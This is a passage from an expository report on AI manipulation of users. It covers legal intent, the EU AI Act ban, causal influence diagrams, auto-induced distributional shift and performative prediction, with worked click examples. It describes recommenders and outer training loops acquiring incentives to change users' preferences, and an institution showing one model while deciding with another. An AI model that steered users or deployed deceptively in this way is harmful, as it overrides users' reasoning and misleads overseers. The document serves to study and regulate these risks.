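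Ashton and Franklin later argued for a broader view, in which model-free learners can have a habitual kind of intent. They start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, in which people act with the intention of causing something if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A model-free learner's reward can stand in for wanting. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, which can stand in for believing and for acting on the belief. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch "belief" too far. They also consider Duff's alternative test, which is whether the agent would have seen the action as a failure if the effect had not occurred.

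The failure test gives the same result as Ashton's criteria. Showing the article has failed if the reader does not click, but not if the reader clicks while calm. Ashton and Franklin go further and count any necessary means to an intended end as intended. A recommender built to maximize engagement might therefore intend to change its users' preferences, if it must change them to get that engagement.

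The order of events therefore matters. One headline may enrage readers so that they click in order to argue, which makes anger the means to the click. Another may make them curious, so that they click and become angry only after reading the article, which makes anger a side effect. The table could contain the same 6 percent for both, so someone would have to study the readers to tell them apart. Partly for this reason, Ashton and Franklin conclude that people can call a model-free learner intentional only when they consider it together with the environment that trained it.

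Their comparison with human habit is helpful up to a point. People do many things on purpose without deliberating, such as driving home by the usual route. But the philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom Ashton and Franklin rely, thinks a habitual act is intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some time, perhaps years earlier. A click table has never consciously formed an intention. Ashton and Franklin also mention automatism, the legal defense for people who do something while asleep that would otherwise be a crime, and acknowledge that model-free learners may be unable to act intentionally if they resemble sleepwalkers.

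It seems reasonable to say that a click counter aims for clicks. An outsider can say that it intends to anger people only after tracing how the clicks come about, and even then "intends" means something different from what it means for Skinner's students.

### The European Union's prohibition

Lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate unintended manipulation even if philosophers never agree on what to call it. Carroll and colleagues note that financial market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

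Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that employs subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques if these have "the objective, or the effect" of substantially distorting people's behavior (quoted in *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy). The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and systems intended to modify behavior. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators added the other techniques and the reference to effects during negotiations.

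"Purposefully" might seem to require intent after all. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed that reading in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, while the law was still a draft. Their test looked for an incentive, covertness and intent. They explained intent with Ashton's criteria, one of which is that the system predicts the result of its action. On that reading, a program could fall outside the prohibition because it had no model of the people it affected.

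The Commission took a different approach in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines treat techniques as purposefully manipulative if they exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The prohibition can apply when a system manipulates people even if neither its provider nor the organization using it intended harm, unless the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. A provider whose system learned a manipulative technique in training therefore could not defend itself merely by saying it never asked for the technique. The prohibition also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so understanding what was happening to her would not by itself exclude the case of Klenk's Twitter user.

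These guidelines are not binding. As the law firm Freshfields points out, the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word on what the article means.

The prohibition is also limited to techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm. For example, the guidelines accept a music service that detects users' moods and recommends songs to match, if it avoids exposing them to too much depressing material. A news site that left its readers somewhat more irritable would probably not meet the harm condition, but a system that steered a vulnerable person toward self-harm could.

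Slow changes may be the hardest to catch. Franklin and colleagues worried that a system could change someone's preferences now and affect their behavior only much later, so they wanted the Act to mention preferences explicitly. The adopted wording still refers to behavior, although the Commission reads the ban on subliminal techniques as extending to how people form values and opinions. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, acknowledges that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health through months of conversations that each seem insignificant.

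### A working definition

In judging whether a ban on human models protects people, the effect on users and the process behind it matter more than whether a machine can have intentions. From here on, "manipulation" means systematic influence on people's beliefs or preferences that bypasses their reasons and is selected by a process because it raises the score.

"Systematic" rules out accidents, such as an infuriating article that a program shows once while experimenting. The definition requires selection where the philosophers' accounts require intent. Selection can happen inside a learning program, in an A/B test or in a planner that explicitly models the influence. The influence itself must help raise the score, so anger that readers feel only after clicking does not count unless it brings them back. Passing anger does not count either, unless it changes what they believe or want. The influence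 need not be covert or harmful, though either makes manipulation worse.

"Bypasses" is the least precise part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the word excludes nagging and guilt trips if it means avoiding deliberation altogether, but includes graphic smoking warnings if it means any non-rational influence. Here it means that the change does not come from giving the person a good reason for the new belief or preference. A smoking warning does give a reason, even if the picture is unpleasant.

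True statements can also bypass people's reasoning. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone from flying by talking about recent plane crashes. Similarly, a program that selects news stories gives a reader a reason to lock the door when it shows one accurate report of a burglary. If it has learned to show fifty such reports in a row because worried readers keep clicking, the reader may come to believe that burglary is far more common than it is. That is manipulation under this definition, even if nothing in the program represents worry.

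## Why the incentive comes from the task and not from the model

The program with the burglary reports could raise its score by worrying its readers, because worried readers clicked more. This incentive came from how the readers behaved and how the program was scored, so researchers can look for similar incentives in a diagram of the task without examining the program's internals.

### Causal influence diagrams

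A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with nodes and arrows. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) draw each decision as a square and the utility, which is the score the decision-maker tries to maximize, as a diamond. Circles, called chance nodes, stand for everything else that matters, such as the weather or a reader's mood. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, shows what the decision-maker can observe before choosing.

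The arrows do not show how strong an effect is. Calculating a score also requires probabilities, such as how likely a worried reader is to click, and a policy, which may use only what the information links supply. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains, the completed model and the policy together determine the probability of every outcome.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, drew a diagram for a social media feed that tries to get as many clicks as possible over some period. It includes this path:

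posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

The diagram represents a worry of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He thinks such a feed makes people more predictable, which makes it easier to send them things they will click on.

### Instrumental control incentives

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can raise its score by influencing that variable. Influence that is only a side effect does not count, nor does influence that would help but that the system cannot exert. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned on the first move, but it has no such incentive if it cannot cause the resignation.

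For the exact definition, let X be the variable, U the score and d a decision that the system could have made but did not. X_d is the value that X would have had under d. U(X_d) is the score if X took that value while the system's actual decision kept all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative d for which

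E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where E stands for the expected value in that situation.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition by imagining two copies of the system's decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the score. For the feed, this would mean showing a user the posts the program chose, but giving that user the opinions that different posts would have produced. If the number of clicks changes, part of the program's score was coming through the user's opinions.

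Nobody can do this to a real user, but the diagram shows whether the incentive is possible. Carey, Langlois and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, which follows the arrows forward, leads from the decision through X to the score. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score, so replacing X with X_d does not change the score. If there is such a path, the incentive exists for at least one choice of how the nodes depend on each other. For example, suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is then 1, which earns a score of 1, and setting X to the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the score to 0.

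This criterion does not depend on whether the system observes X or on how it makes its decision. Carey and colleagues emphasize that the analysis is independent of the system's architecture and assumes only that the system is good enough at getting a high score. The feed in their example chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. If engineers deleted that model, the causal path from posts through later opinions to clicks would remain.

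The diagram also helps explain how the click counter could have an incentive to anger its readers without intending to, on some definitions of intent. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) evaluates intent using the system's beliefs about the world, but an instrumental control incentive using the world as it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proved that intent requires the same kind of path as the incentive, but for intent the path has to run through the world as the system believes it to be. A click counter has no beliefs about anger, so a diagram of its beliefs would have no node for anger.

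An arrow in a diagram means only that one thing can affect another. A company might draw an arrow from posts to opinions and then find that a year of posts changes nobody's mind. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. Carey adds that the criterion does not measure how strong the incentive is. A feed that gains one click in a million by changing its users has the same diagram as one that doubles its clicks that way.

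Even a strong incentive matters mainly if a system is capable enough to act on it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave open what that takes, which might be advanced causal reasoning. But they also quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", which fits the fungus that steers ants.

Nobody can draw the diagram without knowing how posts affect people. The people who check the program therefore need some model of its users, even if the program is banned from having one.

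### Response incentives

An instrumental control incentive concerns the variables a system benefits from changing, while a response incentive concerns those it has to react to. A variable has a response incentive if changing it would lead every optimal policy to make a different decision in at least some circumstances.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well on a test. Online lectures affect attendance, and attendance affects test results, so the lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance. The number of graduate students in the class also affects attendance. The lecturer knows this number in advance and should take it into account but cannot change it, so it has a response incentive. Student illness matters too, but it has neither incentive because the lecturer can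 neither foresee nor affect it. The lecturer has read the reviews of their latest paper, but these also have neither incentive because they are irrelevant to the test.

A response incentive depends on information links, so withholding information can remove it. Carey gives the hypothetical example of a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school's quality affects the student's grades. The most accurate predictions would therefore vary with race, even though race is not an input. If the university stops telling the program which school an applicant attended, the response incentive on race disappears.

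A ban on modeling minds can stop a program from tailoring its output to each person, but it doesn't remove the incentive to change people. A news program with no information about individual readers cannot pick out the anxious ones and send them burglary reports. It can still send burglary reports to everybody, and if these worry enough readers, and worried readers click more, the program gets more clicks. Hiding the readers from the program removes information links, but the incentive comes from the causal path from stories to readers to clicks, which is still there.

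### A worked example

Suppose a website shows each user ten items in a row. Users click a neutral item with probability 0.3, whatever they have seen before. A new user clicks a provocative item with probability only 0.2, but each provocative item shown raises the probability for the next one by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.8. After k provocative items, the probability is therefore

p(k) = min(0.2 + 0.1k, 0.8).

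The company has two schedules, one with ten neutral items and one with ten provocative items. The table gives the expected number of clicks after each item.

| Item | Chance of a click on a provocative item | Provocative schedule, total so far | Neutral schedule, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
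| 6 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

The provocative schedule starts behind, draws level at the third item and ends with almost twice as many clicks.

The company now runs an A/B test on a few users and keeps the schedule with the higher average ten-item total. An item that users click with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, which comes to 2.1 for the neutral schedule and 1.95 for the provocative one. With n users per schedule, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

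√((2.1 + 1.95) / n).

With five users on each schedule, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 clicks. The expected difference is 2.9 clicks, or about 3.2 standard errors, so a test on ten people would pick the neutral schedule less than once in a thousand times.

The test stores only two averages. It has no model of any user and no record of who clicked on what or whether the clicks came early or late. A schedule of items that users liked from the beginning, and clicked with a steady probability of 0.59, would also average 5.9, so the test cannot distinguish a schedule that suits its users from one that changes them.

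The two-copies definition makes it possible to calculate how many clicks depend on changing the users. If the provocative items are still shown but the users stay as they would have been after the neutral schedule, the probability of a click stays at 0.2 and the total falls from 5.9 to 2.0. The other 3.9 clicks depend on the change in users' inclination to click provocative items, so there is an instrumental control incentive on that inclination. The provocative schedule gets more clicks than the neutral one only because it changes users. If showing items did not change them, it would get one click fewer.

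The table is not enough to tell whether the provocative schedule manipulates its users. Chess lessons could produce the same numbers if beginners found the lessons dull and enjoyed them more as they improved. By the working definition, the schedule is manipulative if it changes what users want or believe without giving them a good reason, for example by making them feel under attack.

### More knowledge and less influence

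A myopic chooser on this website does not change its users, even if it has their exact current click probabilities. The neutral item has a 0.3 chance of a click and the alternative has 0.2, so the chooser shows the neutral item. This leaves the user unchanged, so the chooser makes the same choice all ten times and averages 3.0 clicks. The A/B test does change users, although it uses much less information about them.

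This protection fails if a user has already seen two provocative items somewhere else, because the probability of a click on the next one is then 0.4 and the myopic chooser will show provocative items from then on. The incentive also exists even when the myopic chooser does not respond to it. An outer loop that compared whole programs by their ten-item totals would replace the myopic chooser with the provocative schedule.

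A planner with a model of its users would find the same incentive by prediction. A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of this line of research, describes a feed that suggests five posts in turn. A user follows each link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the site. Only 40 percent of users follow the first link to a panda post, but doing so changes their opinion of pandas, and they follow every later panda link. Five cat posts earn about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts earn 2.0. The feed's predictive model already contains these facts, so the feed can choose pandas before anyone has seen one. Without the model, an A/B test would need about 65 users per version for the difference to reach three standard errors. The model makes that test on 130 users unnecessary, but panda posts earn the same number of clicks with or without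 it.

### Where to look for the optimizer

The winning schedule in the worked example is a list of ten items, and it seems odd to say that a list has an incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, which is the same kind of check that Carroll and colleagues use for intent. By this definition, the winning list is not an agent on its own, but the A/B test together with the schedules is, because it would choose the neutral schedule on a website where items did not change users.

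Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep working as before and the room would get colder. Designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do adapt. The same is true of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop adapting once training ends. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Someone who inspected only the finished program could therefore miss most of what directs it toward getting clicks.

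Whether the criterion finds an incentive also depends on which part of a system the diagram treats as the decision-maker. Carey credits Paul Christiano with the example of a model-free learner that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows the whole learner maximizing reward, the learner's future surroundings lie on the path to its score, and the criterion allows an incentive to shape them. If it shows only the component that picks the highest estimate, with the estimate as its score, the effect on the surroundings looks like a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same machine, so any harmful influence on its surroundings could be just as finely tuned to getting reward whichever diagram is used.

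A diagram of a deployed system should include every process that selects by results, such as tuning and A/B tests, as well as the program itself. A diagram of the myopic chooser alone would show no incentive to change users, even though the company that tests it against other programs would still be selecting for programs that change them.

### What the discovery depends on

In the example, the provocative schedule is easy to find because the company has already written it down and tests only one alternative. Suppose instead that the company starts with ten neutral items and changes one at a time, keeping only changes that raise the total. One provocative item lowers the expected total from 3.0 to 2.9, because the change in the user raises the total only if more provocative items follow. The company undoes the change and never reaches the provocative schedule. Carey describes the same kind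 of dependence with a lock that opens only at 9-9, where setting the second digit correctly doesn't help if the first is wrong.

A less careful search would do better. If a program writes schedules by flipping a coin for each item, about 83 percent of them will contain at least four provocative items, enough to beat the neutral schedule. A typical one has five and earns 3.5 clicks, only half a click more than the neutral schedule, so the test now needs about 150 users per schedule to reach three standard errors. From there, each additional provocative item raises the total, so changing one item at a time leads to 5.9 clicks without anyone having to think of provoking users.

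Trial and error can still fail when there are too many options. With two kinds of item there are 1,024 possible schedules, which a large website could test, but with twenty kinds there are about ten trillion. A search can succeed without trying them all if partial changes already help, as they do here once a schedule has a few provocative items. If a trick works only when every step is right, a system without a model of people has little chance of finding it, while a planner that understands people might work it out.

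Feedback also has to arrive before the company chooses a schedule. A company that compared clicks after only two items would keep the neutral schedule, which is ahead by 0.6 clicks to 0.5 at that point. A ten-item test would miss a change in users that took a year to increase clicks.

Ten users are enough in the example only because the effect is so large. At Upworthy, the effect of one more negative word was so small that detecting it at three standard errors in a test of two headlines would take about 2.4 million viewers per headline. A program that pooled many smaller tests could use fewer viewers per headline, but trial and error still works better for systems that deal with very large numbers of people.

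The example also assumes that people react in a fixed way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that causal influence diagrams model a single agent in an otherwise random environment, while real systems interact with people who have their own aims. If a fixed share of users leaves whenever a site gets too provocative, lowering the later click probabilities is enough to account for it. But if users work out what the company is selecting for and change their habits to discourage it, their behavior depends on the company's policy, and the diagram needs decision nodes for them too. Carey expects that adding other decision-makers could rule out some incentives that the simple criterion allows and create others that it misses.

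## Learners that change the people they learn from

A news site that retrains its program every week on the latest clicks is learning from readers whom last week's program has already influenced. Most training methods, however, assume that the data are samples from a fixed source. That assumption is reasonable for a program that learns to recognize cats in photographs, because its guesses don't change what cats look like.

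*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. A crash-prediction program trained in summer will receive unfamiliar data when it snows, but that shift is not auto-induced, because the program did not cause the snow.

The shift can take two forms. Covariate shift changes who uses the system. If a media outlet publishes inflammatory stories, people with extreme views may arrive and moderates may leave, so its program serves a different audience even if no reader has changed. Concept shift changes what a given user wants. People who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable afterwards, and they may take more interest in similar stories. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws the same distinction for a hospital's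 triage program, which may affect who arrives without changing how patients' symptoms relate to their illnesses.

A program's score can rise through either form of shift. Only concept shift can be manipulation under the working definition, because driving away a site's moderate readers does not change what they believe or want. Some shifts are also what the designers hoped for. For example, a program that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

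### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues use the term "present incentive" for an incentive in the sense used so far. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the incentivized behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If some types of user are harder to predict than others, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive those users away. This incentive may stay hidden from a myopic recommender that gets no feedback on how its choices affect its later audience. An outer loop that compares several recommenders after their audiences have changed can reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, because it may be too hard to learn what drives those users away, or because there are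 easier ways to become more accurate.

This makes it difficult to study incentives by watching a learner. If the learner doesn't change its users, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the learner may be too small, badly trained or unlucky to have found it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

Hiding an incentive to change people is different from giving the system an incentive to keep them as they are. Researchers who draw this distinction prefer hiding the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

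### A wrong guess that pays off later

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers and tries to keep its squared error low. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous guess for the second was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly zero.

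A learner can therefore make the next round easier to predict by guessing less accurately in this one. Guessing just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the average error in that round, but it removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next round. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an average total error of 2 per round, while one that keeps guessing just above 0.5 has about 1.25. Similarly, a news program might make a poor recommendation today if doing so made readers more predictable tomorrow.

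The plain learner adjusted its guesses after each round to reduce that round's error. Its guesses settled near zero, so it passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly ranks them by their latest score. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as how fast each one learns. With large populations, the learners often came to guess above 0.5, although the scoring rule had not changed.

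### A game against one's past self

The other test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
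| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a learner that does what its designers intended will always defect, even though this earns −1/2 per round and constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its later circumstances.

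Each learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Plain learners passed the test, but many failed when the experimenters added population-based training, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying.

One reason is that the outer loop can have a longer horizon than the learners. If the loop ranks them every ten rounds by their latest reward, a steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector scores −1/2, so the loop copies the cooperator. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues tried an outer loop that instead adjusted the learners to maximize their total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

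Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it ranked the learners after every round. The likely cause is a correlation between present and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward. Cooperators can therefore score higher than defectors, even though cooperating in a round always lowers that round's reward.

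For example, in a population of five learners, all five cooperate at first and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the original defector earns −1/2, because it is now playing against its own defection, while the new defector earns 1/2. The outer loop replaces the original defector with a copy of the new one, so there are still only two defectors. Both then earn −1/2, and the outer loop begins to replace them with cooperators, which still earn 0.

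The same correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. Q-learning, a model-free method, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Krueger and colleagues tested a version with γ = 0 that usually took the action with the higher estimate and acted at random 10 percent of the time. In three of the five runs they show, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

Most of these learners' experience of defecting came from defecting repeatedly, which earns about −0.45 on average, and most of their experience of cooperating came from cooperating repeatedly, which earns about −0.05. Defecting could therefore come to look no better than cooperating. Once a learner was mostly cooperating, its occasional random defections earned 1/2, which raised its estimate for defecting until it chose to defect again. A few defections in a row lowered the estimate again.

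The Q-learning result is fragile. Only ten learners failed across all 30 runs, and the experimenters had given each of those ten an invented memory of a bad defection and started it as if it had just cooperated. Learners without this preparation always ended up defecting. But some failures lasted 50,000 rounds, so they were not just a brief phase at the start.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found something similar with two separate Q-learners. Each could put two dollars into a shared pool, which grew by a factor between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. Each player was better off keeping the money, whatever the other did. When the growth factor was high, the learners still cooperated much of the time, in cycles. They had no memory of past play, so they were not rewarding or punishing each other.

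### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which articles each type of user will click. Users who like the top article become more likely to return. Seeing an article at the top also slightly increases a user's interest in that type, whether or not they liked it, and reduces their interest in other types.

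The experimenters ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, both with and without population-based training, an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

More accurate recommenders might change their users more, so the experimenters also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more shift than ordinary training above 60 percent accuracy, and with less below it. Better predictions therefore don't fully explain the extra shift, though only fairly accurate recommenders produced it.

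Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into this early demonstration. The simulation's rules guarantee that showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, so the result is not evidence that real readers respond this way. The pattern also depended on an evenly mixed initial audience and on the audience changing faster than individual interests. The experiment does show that an outer loop can increase a shift that is already possible. The recommenders had a simple model of humans, since they learned what each type of user would click, but the outer loop used only the recommenders' accuracy.

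### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a way to hide the incentive again, called context swapping, which places each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma still loses half a point, but the full point it would have gained in the next round goes to the competitor that takes over its copy of the environment. The outer loop is then less likely to copy the cooperator. This works only if there are more copies of the environment than rounds between rankings.

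In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of plain learners. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners that the outer loop ranked every round, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift when combined with population-based training. Without such training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment because the copies of the site drift apart. A recommendation that works for one audience may be wrong for another, so swapping keeps giving the recommenders users whose responses they have not learned to predict. A company would face this difficulty from the start, as no two groups of real users are identical. It would also have to keep the groups from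 interacting, since the method assumes that the copies do not interact. A different approach is to use path-specific objectives, which exclude from the score any effects that come through changes in users.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such predictions. It gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

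Let θ stand for the settings of a program and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the program is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the program's error on a single piece of data z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the program itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice in this formula because changing them changes both the predictions and the people. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) therefore distinguishes learning, which reduces the risk by predicting people better as they are, from steering, which reduces it by changing people so that they are easier to predict.

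A program is performatively stable if no other program would do better on people as they are after responding to it. Retraining it on their data would give the same program. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data contradicts the program. A program is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which takes into account its effect on people. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a company can check for stability just by retraining, but checking for optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every other program.

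A small example, adapted from one about coin tosses by Perdomo and colleagues, shows how the two can differ. A news site has equal numbers of crime fans and other readers. Left alone, fans click on a crime story 62 percent of the time and the others 38 percent. The site predicts a click probability of 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the others, and displays the story more prominently to readers with higher predictions. As a result, the actual probabilities are 0.62 + 0.25θ for fans and 0.38 − 0.25θ for the others. The average squared error works out as

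PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.24θ + 0.5θ².

| Program | Prediction for fans | Fans who actually click | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to readers before any influence (θ = 0.12) | 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| Stable (θ = 0.16) | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.24) | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

If the site starts with the program in the top row and keeps retraining, its prediction for fans goes from 62 to 65 to 65.75 percent and approaches 66. At 66 percent the prediction is correct, partly because making it influences the outcome.

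The optimal program exaggerates, predicting that 74 percent of fans will click when only 68 percent do. If readers behaved as they do under the stable program, its error would be 0.2308, worse than the stable program's 0.2244. But its exaggeration makes fans click more and the others less, so both groups become easier to predict and the error falls to 0.2212. This is the same trade as the deliberately wrong guess in the prediction test. This kind of steering isn't necessarily manipulation, since a more prominent headline can get more clicks without changing what anyone wants.

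Retraining alone will not find the optimal program. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, explain that retraining uses the data people produce in response to the current program, which doesn't show how they would respond to a different one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that get this information by deploying slightly different versions, measuring each one's error after people have responded, and moving toward the better ones. These methods do not need a model of how people respond.

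An A/B test on the crime site could therefore select the optimal program over the stable one. The difference in error is so small that the test would need about 64,000 predictions per version to reach three standard errors. Each group of readers would also have to see only its own version and finish responding to it before the error is measured.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the search becomes extremely slow without a model of people's responses when a program has many adjustable settings, and that even a somewhat inaccurate model can lead to a nearly optimal program with far less data. They also discuss performative power, which measures how far a company can move its users and limits how much it can gain by steering them. In one simple economic model, this power grows when a company can personalize its predictions and disappears when two companies offer interchangeable services.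 A ban on modeling people could therefore weaken steering as well as slow the search for ways to do it.

### How strongly people respond

The gain from steering also depends on the people. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the settings of the stable and optimal programs can differ by at most

2Lε / γ,

where ε measures how much people's data can change when the settings change, L how quickly the loss can change with the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If people barely respond, ε is close to 0 and there is little room for steering.

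They also proved that retraining converges to a single stable program if ε is small enough compared with how the loss behaves. On the crime site, each retraining cuts the distance to the stable program to a quarter of what it was. Strong responses can prevent convergence. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the program predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less, as when drivers avoid any road that an app predicts will be busy. Each retraining then switches the prediction between 1 and 0, forever.

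Researchers know little about how strongly people respond in practice. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, few experiments in this field have used real deployments. Most take an existing dataset and add a made-up rule for how people react. Real reactions can take years, and a company sees reactions only to the program it has deployed.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining can settle even when a program's influence is strong. Suppose the average time people spend watching a video is αq + βf. Here q is the video's quality and f is the watch time that the platform predicts, which affects the real watch time because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. If retraining includes a penalty δ on large predictions, the next prediction is

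(αq + βf) / (1 + δ).

With β at 2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. Setting the penalty δ to 3 makes them settle at αq/2. Every prediction is then proportional to quality, so the platform ranks its videos correctly even though it strongly influences what people watch.

That conclusion depends on the influence being equally strong for every video. Suppose two videos would each be watched for one minute without any influence, and β is 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. By Hardt's formula for unequal influence, retraining without a penalty settles on predictions of 1.25 and 5 minutes. The platform would rank the second video far higher only because promotion increases its watch time more. A penalty of δ = 1 narrows the predictions to about 0.56 and 0.83 minutes, but the order stays the same. Plain retraining can therefore favor whatever influences people most, even without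 an outer loop or a search for ways to steer them.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues proved that an institution can lower its own risk by showing people one model and making decisions with another. On the crime site, the company could promote the story as if it expected every fan and no one else to click, while privately making accurate predictions. Fans would then click 74.5 percent of the time and the others 25.5 percent, and the company's error would fall to about 0.19, compared with 0.2212 for the optimal program.

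Influence can also build up slowly. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modeled an AI that can only give advice. A person follows its advice in a share ε of decisions, and after each message this share becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how much the message builds it. Flattering messages, for example, might have a high η. If a person relies on the AI for 20 percent of decisions, with δ at 0.05 and η at 0.1, the next share is 27 percent.

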